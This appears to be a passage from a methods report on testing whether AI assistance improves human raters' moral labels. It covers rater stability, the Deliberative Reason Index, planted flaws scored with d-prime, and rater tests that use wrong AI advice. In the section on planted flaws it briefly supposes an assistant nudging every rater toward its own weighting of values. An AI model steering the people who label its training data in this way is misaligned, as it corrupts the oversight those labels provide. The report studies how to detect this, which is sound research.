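To interpret how stable assisted raters are, a researcher needs to know how stable people are without assistance. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) has the longest series of repeated moral judgments in this report. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in varying order. In the first study, the patients differed in features such as past crimes and number of children. The second study used five features, including time on the waiting list. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only participants who gave at least half of the requested answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

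They defined stability as

stability = times a person made her more common choice / times she saw the pair

On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, average stability was at least 99% in both studies. On the pairs meant to be controversial, it was 90% to 95% in the first study and 86% to 88% in the second, so people departed from their usual answer 5% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract, however, gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

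This definition gives higher figures than test-retest stability. If a person makes the same choice on eight of ten occasions, her stability is 80%, but two of her answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time. Someone who decides by coin toss on all ten occasions will have an average stability of about 62%, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. Percentages from these studies therefore can't be compared directly with the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment.

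Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with more people. They showed six pairs twice in every session and analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The rate in the wider population may be higher, because two-thirds of the 1,227 people who passed every attention check completed fewer than three sessions, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious.

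Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of instability in these studies. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature, then used the weights to score the patients. Answers to controversial pairs were less stable when the two patients' scores were close (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the difference in scores). People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. In the second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so misclicks can't explain much of the instability.

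Ghafouri and colleagues found larger changes in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The average difference was 35 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 57% of the cases the person had no real preference, and that in 32% they had formed one on the spot. It is less clear how common such changes are, because the reported rate is 20% of similar pairs in the main text but 55% in an appendix that counts many more pairs.

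None of these tasks closely resembles labelling Mira's case, but the gap between easy and controversial choices is a reason to report stability separately for clear and contested cases. Assisted raters who were 99% stable on contested cases would be more stable than people in any of these studies, and the researcher should suspect copying.

### Noise or a change of mind

A changed label may be a slip, or the rater may have thought further. After labelling forty cases about families and money, Ana might work out that she cares more about broken agreements than about privacy. Her later labels would then be better than her earlier ones, but the changes would lower her stability score.

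Keswani and colleagues looked for signs of such development by fitting a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. People whose answers were relatively stable relied on fewer features of the patients over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading everything. Another group of 153 people, whose answers and models were both unstable, kept changing the weight they gave to different features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and need to collect reasons as well.

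Fitted models can also exaggerate change within a person. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The same procedure was applied to an artificial decision-maker that followed one fixed rule, and its models agreed on only 89%, so about half of the apparent change within a person may come from fitting a model to 60 choices.

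A third labelling session helps distinguish noise from a lasting change of view. Suppose a rater's view stays the same, and each time she sees a case she independently answers "wrong" with probability p. If her first two labels differ, her third is equally likely to match either one. The sequences "wrong, acceptable, acceptable" and "acceptable, wrong, wrong" have a combined probability of p(1 − p), and so do the two sequences in which she switches back. This holds for any p, so it also holds for a group of raters with different tendencies. If 40 labels change between the first and second sessions, noise alone would leave about 20 of them changed in the third. If 34 stay changed, most of those raters have probably changed their view, unless they remember their second answer.

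A lasting change in a rater's label can still be for the worse. She may have settled on a shortcut or accepted a poor argument. The researcher can show her both labels and both sets of reasons, and ask which label she now stands by. Her choice is closer to a considered judgment, in Rawls's sense, than either label alone, although she may defend the later one just to appear consistent.

Better information can lower stability, just as it can lower agreement. After reading considerations on both sides, Ana may find that a case she thought was easy is actually close, and then label it differently from week to week.

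### Copied labels are stable too

A rater who always copies an assistant that always gives the same verdict is perfectly consistent. This is the main trap in using consistency to evaluate assistance. Suppose Ana's own stability is 85%, and that she copies the assistant on 80% of cases, the same ones in both sessions. Her stability with assistance is

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.97

The result is the same even if the assistant chose its verdicts by tossing a coin, as long as it repeats them. Copying the assistant raises her consistency across framings and orders in the same way. If she also copies its ranking of the acts, her comparisons will be transitive.

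*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) gives a direct example of a model's consistency improving without better judgment. The researchers trained a small language model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels. They had the model compare its own arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it chose. They then tested it on separate moral benchmarks.

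| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Conflicts where it sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Posts where it accepted the writer's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables matched to the correct moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Order consistency improved sharply, the model's tendency to side with the narrator barely changed, and the other two measures got worse. The researchers also gave the untrained model four chosen examples in its prompt. Order flips fell to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but the model accepted the writer's framing in 29.0% of posts. One kind of consistency is a poor guide to another, and a researcher who checked only the order of options would have drawn the wrong conclusion about this model. The experiment did not involve people, so it doesn't show how assistance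 affects raters' consistency.

Real assistants may also be less stable than the one Ana copies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied how they asked four models for a verdict, for example by requesting the explanation first or by moving the instructions to a system message. Two structured formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. When they added a third format that asked for free-form advice, all three matched in 35.7% of cases. Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two violations in each question. In 26 of 30 comparisons, this changed either a model's ranking of moral principles or the places where its choices failed to form a ranking.

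An assistant whose text varies from one run to the next could make raters less consistent, so the researcher has to decide whether the retest should include that variation. If she saves the assistant's text about Mira and shows it again, changes in the labels come from the raters. If the assistant writes a new text each time, the test measures the raters and the assistant together, which is closer to how a developer would use them. She faces the same choice in a framing check. Using one saved text for both wordings could hide the raters' own sensitivity to wording, while using a new text for each would add the assistant's sensitivity.

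The best remedy for the copying problem is to retest raters without help. Raters label each case alone, label it again after reading the assistant's text, and label it alone again two weeks later. If 100 labels change after raters read the text and 55 of them stay changed in the last session, the text had little lasting effect, because by the earlier calculation noise alone would leave about half of the changed labels in place. If 90 stay changed, the text had a lasting effect. The second-look control group shows how many changes last without AI help, which is a better baseline than 50% because people remember their answers.

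The raters may have remembered only the verdict. To check, the researcher can replace the original case with a parallel one, in which a woman lends money to a colleague, grants an extension and then tells their manager. If the assistant's text taught Ana to look for the extension, she should notice it here too, whereas remembering only that Mira acted wrongly won't help her much.

Another remedy is for the researcher to repeat the test with the same considerations but change their phrasing, length and order. If Ana's label flips, she was probably responding to the style of the text, or she has no settled view. This works best when the text doesn't suggest a verdict, because a rater who copies the suggestion will give the same label however the rest is worded.

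### The Deliberative Reason Index

Consistency can also be a property of a group. The more closely Ana and Ben agree on which considerations matter and how much, the more similar we would expect their verdicts to be. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how closely agreement on considerations matches agreement on conclusions. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) used it in *How Deliberation Happens* to study citizens' juries and similar forums, where members of the public discuss a policy question over several hours or days.

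Before and after the discussion, each participant privately sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue by how much she agrees with them, and ranks a handful of policies. The researcher takes every pair of participants and calculates two correlations, one between their responses to the statements and one between their rankings of the policies. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

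DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |r − q|

where r is a pair's correlation on considerations, q is its correlation on preferences, and the average covers all pairs. A score of 1 means that the two match for every pair. Flechtner gives the lowest possible score as −1, but r and q can differ by as much as 2, so the formula can go down to −3.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate statements such as "Debts are private" and then judge a series of cases about families and money.

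| Pair | Considerations (r) | Verdicts (q) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Chloe | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Chloe | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The average gap is 0.3, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Most of the gap comes from Ben and Chloe, who reach similar verdicts although they care about different things. Suppose Ben then thinks harder about what his values imply, and the correlation between his verdicts and Chloe's falls to 0. Their gap shrinks to 0.2 and the DRI rises to 0.67, even though they now agree less. The index is attractive for moral labels because raters can score well while still disagreeing.

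Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index rose in 16 of 19 forums. In a model of all the forums, taking part raised it by 0.113. The largest effect they describe was in an Australian jury on the future of a road through a rainforest, where the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. They attribute the low starting score to misleading political claims that had divided people who shared many concerns. In a Swedish study, the index rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the surveys. All 19 forums took place in Western countries, and two consisted of stakeholders rather than ordinary citizens.

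### Scores from random answers

Niemeyer and colleagues say that random answers produce a DRI close to 0. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) reports scores of roughly 0.30 to 0.6 from random answers. In the main simulations, the average was 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. Random answers can score high because two correlations near zero are also near each other. If r is 0.05 and q is −0.05, both correlations are weak, but the gap is only 0.1, so the pair contributes a score of 0.8.

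The two claims are easier to reconcile once one looks at what Veri simulated. Those simulations split a group in half and correlated each consideration with each preference across the people in each half. The forums' index instead correlates pairs of people across statements and policies. For random answers, the size of that index depends mainly on the number of items, and is roughly

1 − 1.6 × √(1/(C − 1) + 1/(P − 1))

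for C considerations and P preferences. With 30 statements and five policies this gives about 0.15, which is fairly close to 0. With ten policies it gives about 0.39. Veri's figures therefore don't carry over directly to forums, but the inflation is real and gets worse as the number of items grows.

Veri's correction gives less weight to pairs in which both correlations are weak:

weight = max(|r|, |q|) / 0.2 if both are below 0.2 in size, and 1 otherwise

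As printed, the correction multiplies the distance between r and q by this weight. That would shrink the distance and raise the score, which is the opposite of what the correction is for. The reported results fit a different calculation, which multiplies closeness by the weight:

closeness = (1 − |r − q| / √2) × weight

corrected DRI = 1 − 2√2 × (1 − average closeness)

When every weight is 1, this gives the same score as the original formula. In Veri's simulations, the corrected index averaged 0.13 for random groups of 30 and −0.09 for groups of 100. The correction changed the scores of real forums much less. In the Swiss town of Winterthur, the original index rose from 0.22 to 0.54 and the corrected one from 0.22 to 0.52. The biggest change was in a forum on health costs, where the correction lowered the starting score from 0.26 to 0.17.

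The correction can sharply lower an individual pair's index. The pair with correlations of 0.05 and −0.05 goes from 0.8 to about −1.2. That is reasonable if the two people answered at random, but they might have thought carefully and hold unrelated views. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so the corrected index is better for spotting careless groups than for judging particular raters.

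### Adapting the index to moral labels

The DRI requires several conclusions from each person, but labeling Mira's case provides only one. A researcher could group about 20 cases that raise similar issues, such as money and privacy within families. Each rater would respond to about 30 general statements and then judge every case. Ratings from 1 to 7 would work better than two labels, because the correlation is undefined for anyone who labels all 20 cases "acceptable".

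With so many conclusions, random answers would produce a DRI of about 0.53, so the researcher can't use 0 as the baseline. She can estimate a better baseline by repeatedly shuffling complete sets of verdicts among the raters and recalculating the index each time. If the real score is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, similarity in verdicts has little to do with similarity in values. Five raters form only ten pairs, so this test needs a larger group.

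Copying also inflates the DRI. If the assistant's text persuades everyone of the same considerations and verdicts, both correlations approach 1, and so does the index. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that such conformity would raise the score, but they argue that it is unlikely in their forums, where people answer the surveys in private and hear advocates from different sides. Raters who all read one text from one assistant don't hear that range of advocates.

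The researcher can reduce the problem by having raters respond to the statements before they see any help, then comparing those responses with their assisted verdicts. Suppose Ben says at the start that families should be open about money, then reads the assistant's texts and judges the cases as if privacy mattered most. His verdicts will differ more from those of other raters who value openness, and the index will tend to fall. The fall would be a warning that his verdicts no longer follow from the values he started with, although he may have changed those values for good reasons. Asking him about the statements again afterwards would show whether his values had changed.

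This use of the index is still a proposal. Flechtner notes that validated survey instruments exist for political deliberation, and calls adapting them to other domains a priority for future work. Forum participants are supposed to develop a shared understanding of what matters by talking to one another, while raters usually work alone. The index may also respond less on moral questions. When Flechtner had groups of five AI agents deliberate on topics from 12 citizens' assemblies, their average gain was 0.029, compared with 0.099 for people. Scores fell on some ethically contested topics, including a Swedish city's policy on begging. Even a real rise would not show whether the raters' values are sound, since raters who share a prejudice and apply it consistently would get a high score.

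## Planting known flaws in the material being judged

A researcher who doesn't know whether Mira acted wrongly can still know that an argument about her contains a mistake, if the researcher put it there. A planted flaw of this kind provides an answer key for one narrow question, whether the rater noticed it, and leaves the moral question open. (Errors placed in the assistant's own text test something else: whether raters follow bad advice.)

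### Flaws suited to moral material

The 200 cases only describe what people did, so they contain no reasoning to damage. The researcher can attach a short written judgment to each case, similar to the model answers that developers ask people to rate. For Mira's case it might read:

> Tom had until Christmas to repay, and telling their parents embarrassed him. But Mira had never promised to keep the loan private, and the holiday gave her reason to worry about her money. Each of them should have spoken to the other first. On balance, what she did was acceptable.

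Small edits can introduce different flaws:

| Flaw | How it could appear |
|---|---|
| An affected person left out | The text never mentions what the disclosure did to Tom. |
| A misstated fact | "Tom was already two months late in repaying." |
| A principle applied to one party only | The text faults Tom for not speaking to Mira first, but doesn't fault Mira for not speaking to him. |
| A conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasons | "Mira had never promised to keep the loan private, so telling their parents was the kindest thing to do." |

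Guidelines for good moral reasoning suggest further flaws to plant. *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of dilemmas with expert-written scoring criteria, told the experts that a good answer doesn't highlight morally irrelevant factors or make unwarranted assumptions about people's motives. A flawed judgment of Mira could therefore claim that Tom never meant to repay her.

Some of these flaws also occur naturally. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had four language models reason about 100 everyday dilemmas. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, their reasoning mentioned at most one affected party in up to 31% of cases, depending on the model.

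### Building the test

The test has five steps:

1. Write a sound judgment of each case and a second version with one flaw, keeping the verdict and everything else the same as far as possible. Half the judgments should conclude "acceptable" and half "wrong", so that raters gain nothing by favouring one verdict.
2. Ask independent reviewers, who will not serve as raters, to confirm that the flaw is real and serious enough to matter.
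3. Show each rater one version of each case, chosen at random, with the same share of flawed versions in the assisted and unassisted conditions.
4. Give the assistant the same instructions for both versions, without telling it which is flawed.
5. Ask each rater whether the written judgment has a serious flaw, what the flaw is, and whether the act itself was acceptable or wrong.

Reviewers can disagree about whether a flaw matters even in technical material. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair described a published experiment, and the other was the same proposal with a flaw introduced by an edit that typically changed 2% of the text. Reviewers with graduate training in the field compared the two versions in a sample of pairs without knowing which was the original, then saw the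 intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. Their verdicts led to an estimate that 86% of the pairs were valid. In most of the rejected pairs, reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method but saw the change as a legitimate alternative, a trade-off or a concern that depended on unstated assumptions.

This problem is probably worse for moral material, because what one person sees as a flaw may be another's considered view. One safeguard is to recruit some reviewers who think Mira acted acceptably and others who think she acted wrongly, and to keep a flaw only if both groups recognise it. Both groups should be able to agree that the text gets the repayment date wrong, but they may not agree that it gives too little weight to Tom's privacy, so that should not count as a planted flaw.

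The clean versions need checking too. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six language models review short programs from standard test collections. When asked to explain and fix problems, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct under the original scoring. Later tests found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit. With corrected labels, the figure was 5.9%, because many of the apparent false alarms had come from faulty labels.

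Moral judgments are especially likely to contain unintended omissions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) compared *MoReBench*'s scoring criteria, which philosophers wrote, with criteria that 11 language models wrote for the same dilemmas. Across 100 of these dilemmas, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by 2.26 to 1. Zhu and Lazar relied partly on another model to identify the differences, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. Still, a rater who objects to a "clean" judgment of Mira may have found a real gap. Reviewers who don't know which raters had help should therefore examine objections to the clean versions before the researcher counts them as false alarms.

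Editing can also leave traces, such as an awkward sentence, that give the flaw away. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) controlled for this by comparing how automated reviews changed after edits that broke a paper's reasoning and after edits that left it sound. In the moral study, the researcher could likewise reword a sentence in each clean version without changing its meaning.

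Showing raters one version at a time matters because a side-by-side comparison makes the flaw easier to find. Every model Ebadian and colleagues tested did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it scored proposals separately than when it compared them. In ordinary work, raters would see only one judgment of Mira.

### Scoring detection and the effect on the label

A rater can notice a flaw and reasonably keep her moral label. Ana may see that the text gets the deadline wrong and still think the parents ought to know about the debt. The researcher therefore needs separate scores for whether raters notice a flaw and whether it changes their labels.

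She measures that effect by comparing the labels raters give after each version. In an invented example, the flawed judgments all misstate a fact in favour of the person being judged. Unassisted raters call the act "wrong" 50% of the time after the clean version and 38% after the flawed one. For assisted raters, the figures are 50% and 46%. Assistance has reduced the flaw's effect from 12 percentage points to 4. This is good evidence that the moral labels improved, because a false statement about the deadline doesn't justify any verdict.

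To measure detection, the researcher needs the hit rate, which is the share of flawed judgments that raters object to, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean judgments they object to. Both rates must count the same answer on the form as an objection. If a hit required naming the planted flaw but any complaint counted as a false alarm, the rates would not be comparable. The researcher can separately report how many hits named the right flaw.

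Signal detection theory combines the rates into a measure of how well raters tell flawed judgments from clean ones, called d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of how readily they object, called the criterion, c. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that raters object equally often to flawed and clean judgments. A lower c means that they need less evidence before they object.

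Suppose help produces these invented results:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30% | 48% |
| False alarms | 10% | 22% |
| d′ | −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76 | −0.05 − (−0.77) = 0.72 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The assisted raters object more often to everything, and they are no better at telling flawed judgments from clean ones, so reporting only the hits would misleadingly suggest a large improvement. The model predicts that unassisted raters would have caught about 49% of the flaws if they had lowered their threshold for objecting until they raised false alarms 22% of the time. Telling raters to be more critical might have worked as well as giving them the assistant.

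Whether objecting more often is useful depends on how common flaws are. If half the judgments are flawed, AI help raises the share that raters classify correctly from 60% to 63%. If only 10% are flawed, it lowers that share from 84% to 75%. A test with many planted flaws can therefore make an overcritical assistant look useful when it would make raters less accurate in ordinary work.

The share of flaws can also affect how raters respond. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were AI-written after reading that either 20% or 80% of them were. The higher figure made the models more inclined to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while d′ changed little and in no consistent direction. If assisted raters expected more flaws than unassisted raters, their answers could shift in the same way.

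If a rater has no false alarms, z is infinite and d′ can't be calculated. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) handles this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 0 false alarms out of 20 becomes 0.5/21, or 2.4%. Estimates of d′ are also imprecise. With 500 flawed and 500 clean judgments per condition, the margin of error on the change in d′ in the example would be about 0.25 even if every judgment were independent, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.72 is compatible with a modest improvement. The standard formula also assumes that the evidence raters perceive varies equally for flawed and clean material, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. Researchers can check that assumption by asking raters how sure they are, from 1 to 7, that a flaw exists, and then comparing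 hits and false alarms at several thresholds.

Benk and Miller found a pattern like the invented one in a word-puzzle experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. The AI's recommendations lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working alone, and lowered it most when they came with an explanation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between conditions. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. This is a reason to expect considerations to shift raters' thresholds less than suggestions do, but nobody has shown it for moral judgments.

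Help doesn't have to increase false alarms. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met legal requirements. With an AI tool, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. Their positive findings were generally more accurate, and there was no evidence that they missed more. Reviewers could verify the tool's output because the requirements had checkable answers and the tool supplied citations. Raters can also check an assistant's output if it quotes the sentence about Christmas.

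### Critiques of summaries and code

OpenAI researchers Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used planted flaws to study AI assistance in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They paid people to write summaries that answered questions about a text. The same people also wrote misleading summaries with a flaw that would be hard to detect, and recorded the critique that a careful reader should make. Other people then wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could. Those with AI help saw eight critiques from a model and could adopt or edit them.

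| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Intended critiques found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The rates for intended critiques have standard errors of about 5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of critiques that were valid stayed nearly constant, which suggests that people didn't simply accept whatever the model offered. But they wrote more critiques overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

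Help also made people more critical of summaries that a model had written. With help, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% without it, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. The study had no summaries verified as free of flaws, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate or d′ from it. The 18-point rise in intended critiques is the same size as the rise in hits in the invented example, where discrimination didn't improve. The validity figures make it less likely that discrimination also failed to improve here, but they can't rule it out.

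In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended the method to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques by people, by models, and by people who had started from a model's draft, without knowing the source of each critique. CriticGPT, a model the researchers had trained mostly on inserted bugs, caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did.

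In a test on bugs that people had found in ordinary work, reviewers with CriticGPT's help wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers alone. Their critiques also included more trivial or invented problems, though fewer than CriticGPT's own critiques did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The researchers did not know which balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones would be best for training. They warned that AI critics could introduce new, consistent biases into labels. Moral raters who share AI text face the same danger.

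### Planted errors in 2026 studies

More recent studies use larger collections of errors and grade their difficulty. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues such as contradictions, and came in subtle, clear and blatant forms. Twelve AI reviewing systems read both the flawed papers and unaltered copies, though one read only the astrophysics papers. The best system for astrophysics found 70.6% of the errors, and the best for machine learning, a different system, found 81.1%. For moral material, a blatant flaw might say that Mira never agreed to an extension, while a subtle one might say that she agreed to wait until November. Grading flaws this way would show whether help lets raters catch subtle flaws or only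 keeps them from missing obvious ones through inattention.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were wrong. The false-alarm rate used in d′ is a different measure, the share of clean items that a judge flags. Because real papers contain errors, a system could flag every unaltered paper and still be wrong in only a small share of its flags. A moral study should report both figures.

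Omissions are particularly hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People have a similar weakness. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), participants flagged explicit flaws more often than missing elements. A rater and her assistant may therefore both overlook that an argument never mentions Tom. If most planted flaws are misstatements, the test won't reveal this shared weakness.

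People are also poor at finding flaws that require them to go back to the evidence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals working without AI reviewed a plan and a data analysis that contained planted defects. More than half of them noticed most of the defects that were plain from the text, but almost nobody noticed defects that required checking a claim against the results. A misstated deadline in Mira's case is a flaw of this second kind, because finding it requires comparing the written judgment with the story. An assistant that makes that comparison could help a lot.

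But AI help doesn't guarantee that people will check. In the main task of the same study, participants used an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute measure. Of the 15 analyses that included a model, 11 were circular, because they predicted the substitute from the same data used to construct it. None of the participants who produced them noticed. Ma and colleagues chose a task that tends to produce this mistake, and no group did it without AI, so we can't tell whether the agent made people less alert.

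### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones that occur in ordinary work. Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them, and he had to make them subtler, partly by deleting text. McAleese and colleagues offer some evidence against this, since people found their inserted bugs harder to catch than natural ones. But somebody had already caught the natural bugs in that comparison, so it left out the hardest ones.

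A researcher can reduce the mismatch by collecting judgments written by the developer's own model, having reviewers catalogue the flaws in them, and planting similar flaws in similar proportions. She can also test the assistant on unaltered material. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did both with one AI checker. The checker found 60.0% of 90 mistakes planted in research papers. It also raised 316 flags on unaltered papers, and people who examined those flags confirmed 83.2% of them. The second figure shows that the checker finds real mistakes, but not how many it misses.

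A test can also overstate how much an assistant helps if the planted flaws match what it was built to find. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), purpose-built checks caught all 27 planted defects in medical manuscripts, while a general AI reviewer caught 11. Nine of the defects were breaches of style conventions, and the general reviewer caught only one of those. A different list of defects could have produced a much smaller gap. Similarly, an assistant told to "check whether anyone affected is missing" will do well on a test where most of the planted flaws are omissions of affected people. The people who write the flaws should therefore not see the assistant's instructions, and the test should include kinds of flaw that the assistant's developers didn't anticipate.

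Training on planted flaws can still teach a model skills that transfer to other material. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred critiques by McAleese and colleagues' models to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first reviewer had called flawless. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, a person who read the objection agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a serious problem. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and the objections may have persuaded some reviewers.

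The most important limitation for moral labels is that planted flaws test attention and reasoning more than the weighing of values. Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into identifying relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. A misstated deadline tests whether raters can identify facts. A missing person tests that and whether they can turn facts into considerations, while a conclusion that doesn't follow partly tests whether they can recommend a fitting action. None of these flaws tests whether a rater gives Tom's privacy the right weight against Mira's worry about her money. An assistant could help raters find every planted flaw and still push them all toward its own weighting of privacy.

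The method can test weighing to a limited extent by using extreme examples. A researcher could plant the claim that Mira would have been right to let Tom go without urgent medical care because his holiday had annoyed her. Reviewers with very different values would recognise that as a serious mistake in weighing. But this works only where nearly everyone agrees, so it can't show whether assistance improves the weighing in a case like Mira's, where people who have the facts right still reach different verdicts.

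## Testing raters with wrong or reversed advice

Some raters check an assistant's text against the case and their own views, while others defer to it. This difference affects whether the assistant can push them toward its own weighting of privacy. A researcher can find out which they do by giving them text that doesn't deserve their trust. She can replace some of the assistant's true statements with checkable errors, or run a reversed-advice test, in which she randomly assigns the verdict the assistant argues for.

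### Errors in the assistant's text

In Mira's case, the assistant might normally write that Mira had agreed to wait until Christmas, so Tom was not yet late. In the altered text, she had agreed to wait until July, so Tom was already late. The error makes Mira's act look better, and a rater can catch it by rereading the story. Other errors should favour the label "wrong", so that distrust of the assistant doesn't push labels in one direction.

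The researcher randomly assigns raters to see either the true text or the altered one. As with flaws planted in the judged material, the researcher then scores raters' objections to the text separately from the error's effect on their labels.

She also has to record how raters treat correct statements. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people listed unusual uses for a paperclip with the help of AI suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as slicing bread. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions each person submitted. Someone who ignored the assistant would get a perfect score on this measure but no benefit from the assistant.

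The results depend partly on who the raters are. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected AI labels on a factual task. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected. Offering bonuses to the best performers made no meaningful difference.

### Experts who saw planted AI scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran this kind of test on a system of AI agents that scores teaching videos. Scoring these videos is partly subjective, though it isn't a moral task. Twelve people with teaching experience each scored the same 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, so each person rated 120 items. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and reasons for each item, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores. In the instructions,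 they warned the raters that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the changes.

The researchers changed 34 scores by at least two points. They later excluded eight because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Of the 26 valid errors, nine were too generous and 17 were too harsh. The comparison group was 80 unaltered AI scores within one point of the reference score.

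| | Planted errors | Correct AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the AI, from 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Ratings that rejected the AI's score (agreement of 1 or 2) | 44% | 10% |
| Ratings that experts then revised | 21% | 17% |

The AUC was 0.77, meaning experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score in about 77% of comparisons. The rejection rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.1. The experts could tell bad scores from good ones, but they missed more than half of the errors. They caught 29% of errors two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught more generous errors (51%) than harsh ones (40%). A moral study should likewise report errors that excuse a person separately from errors that accuse one.

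Experts revised 21% of their 312 ratings after seeing a planted error. Of those revisions, 17% moved toward the error and away from the reference, so the errors misled experts in about 11 ratings, or 4%. By comparison, 16% of all ratings on correct items moved usefully toward the AI's score. This difference is the study's best evidence that experts weighed what they read. But they had already committed to a score and left most scores unchanged, so people who see the AI's view before forming their own might be easier to mislead.

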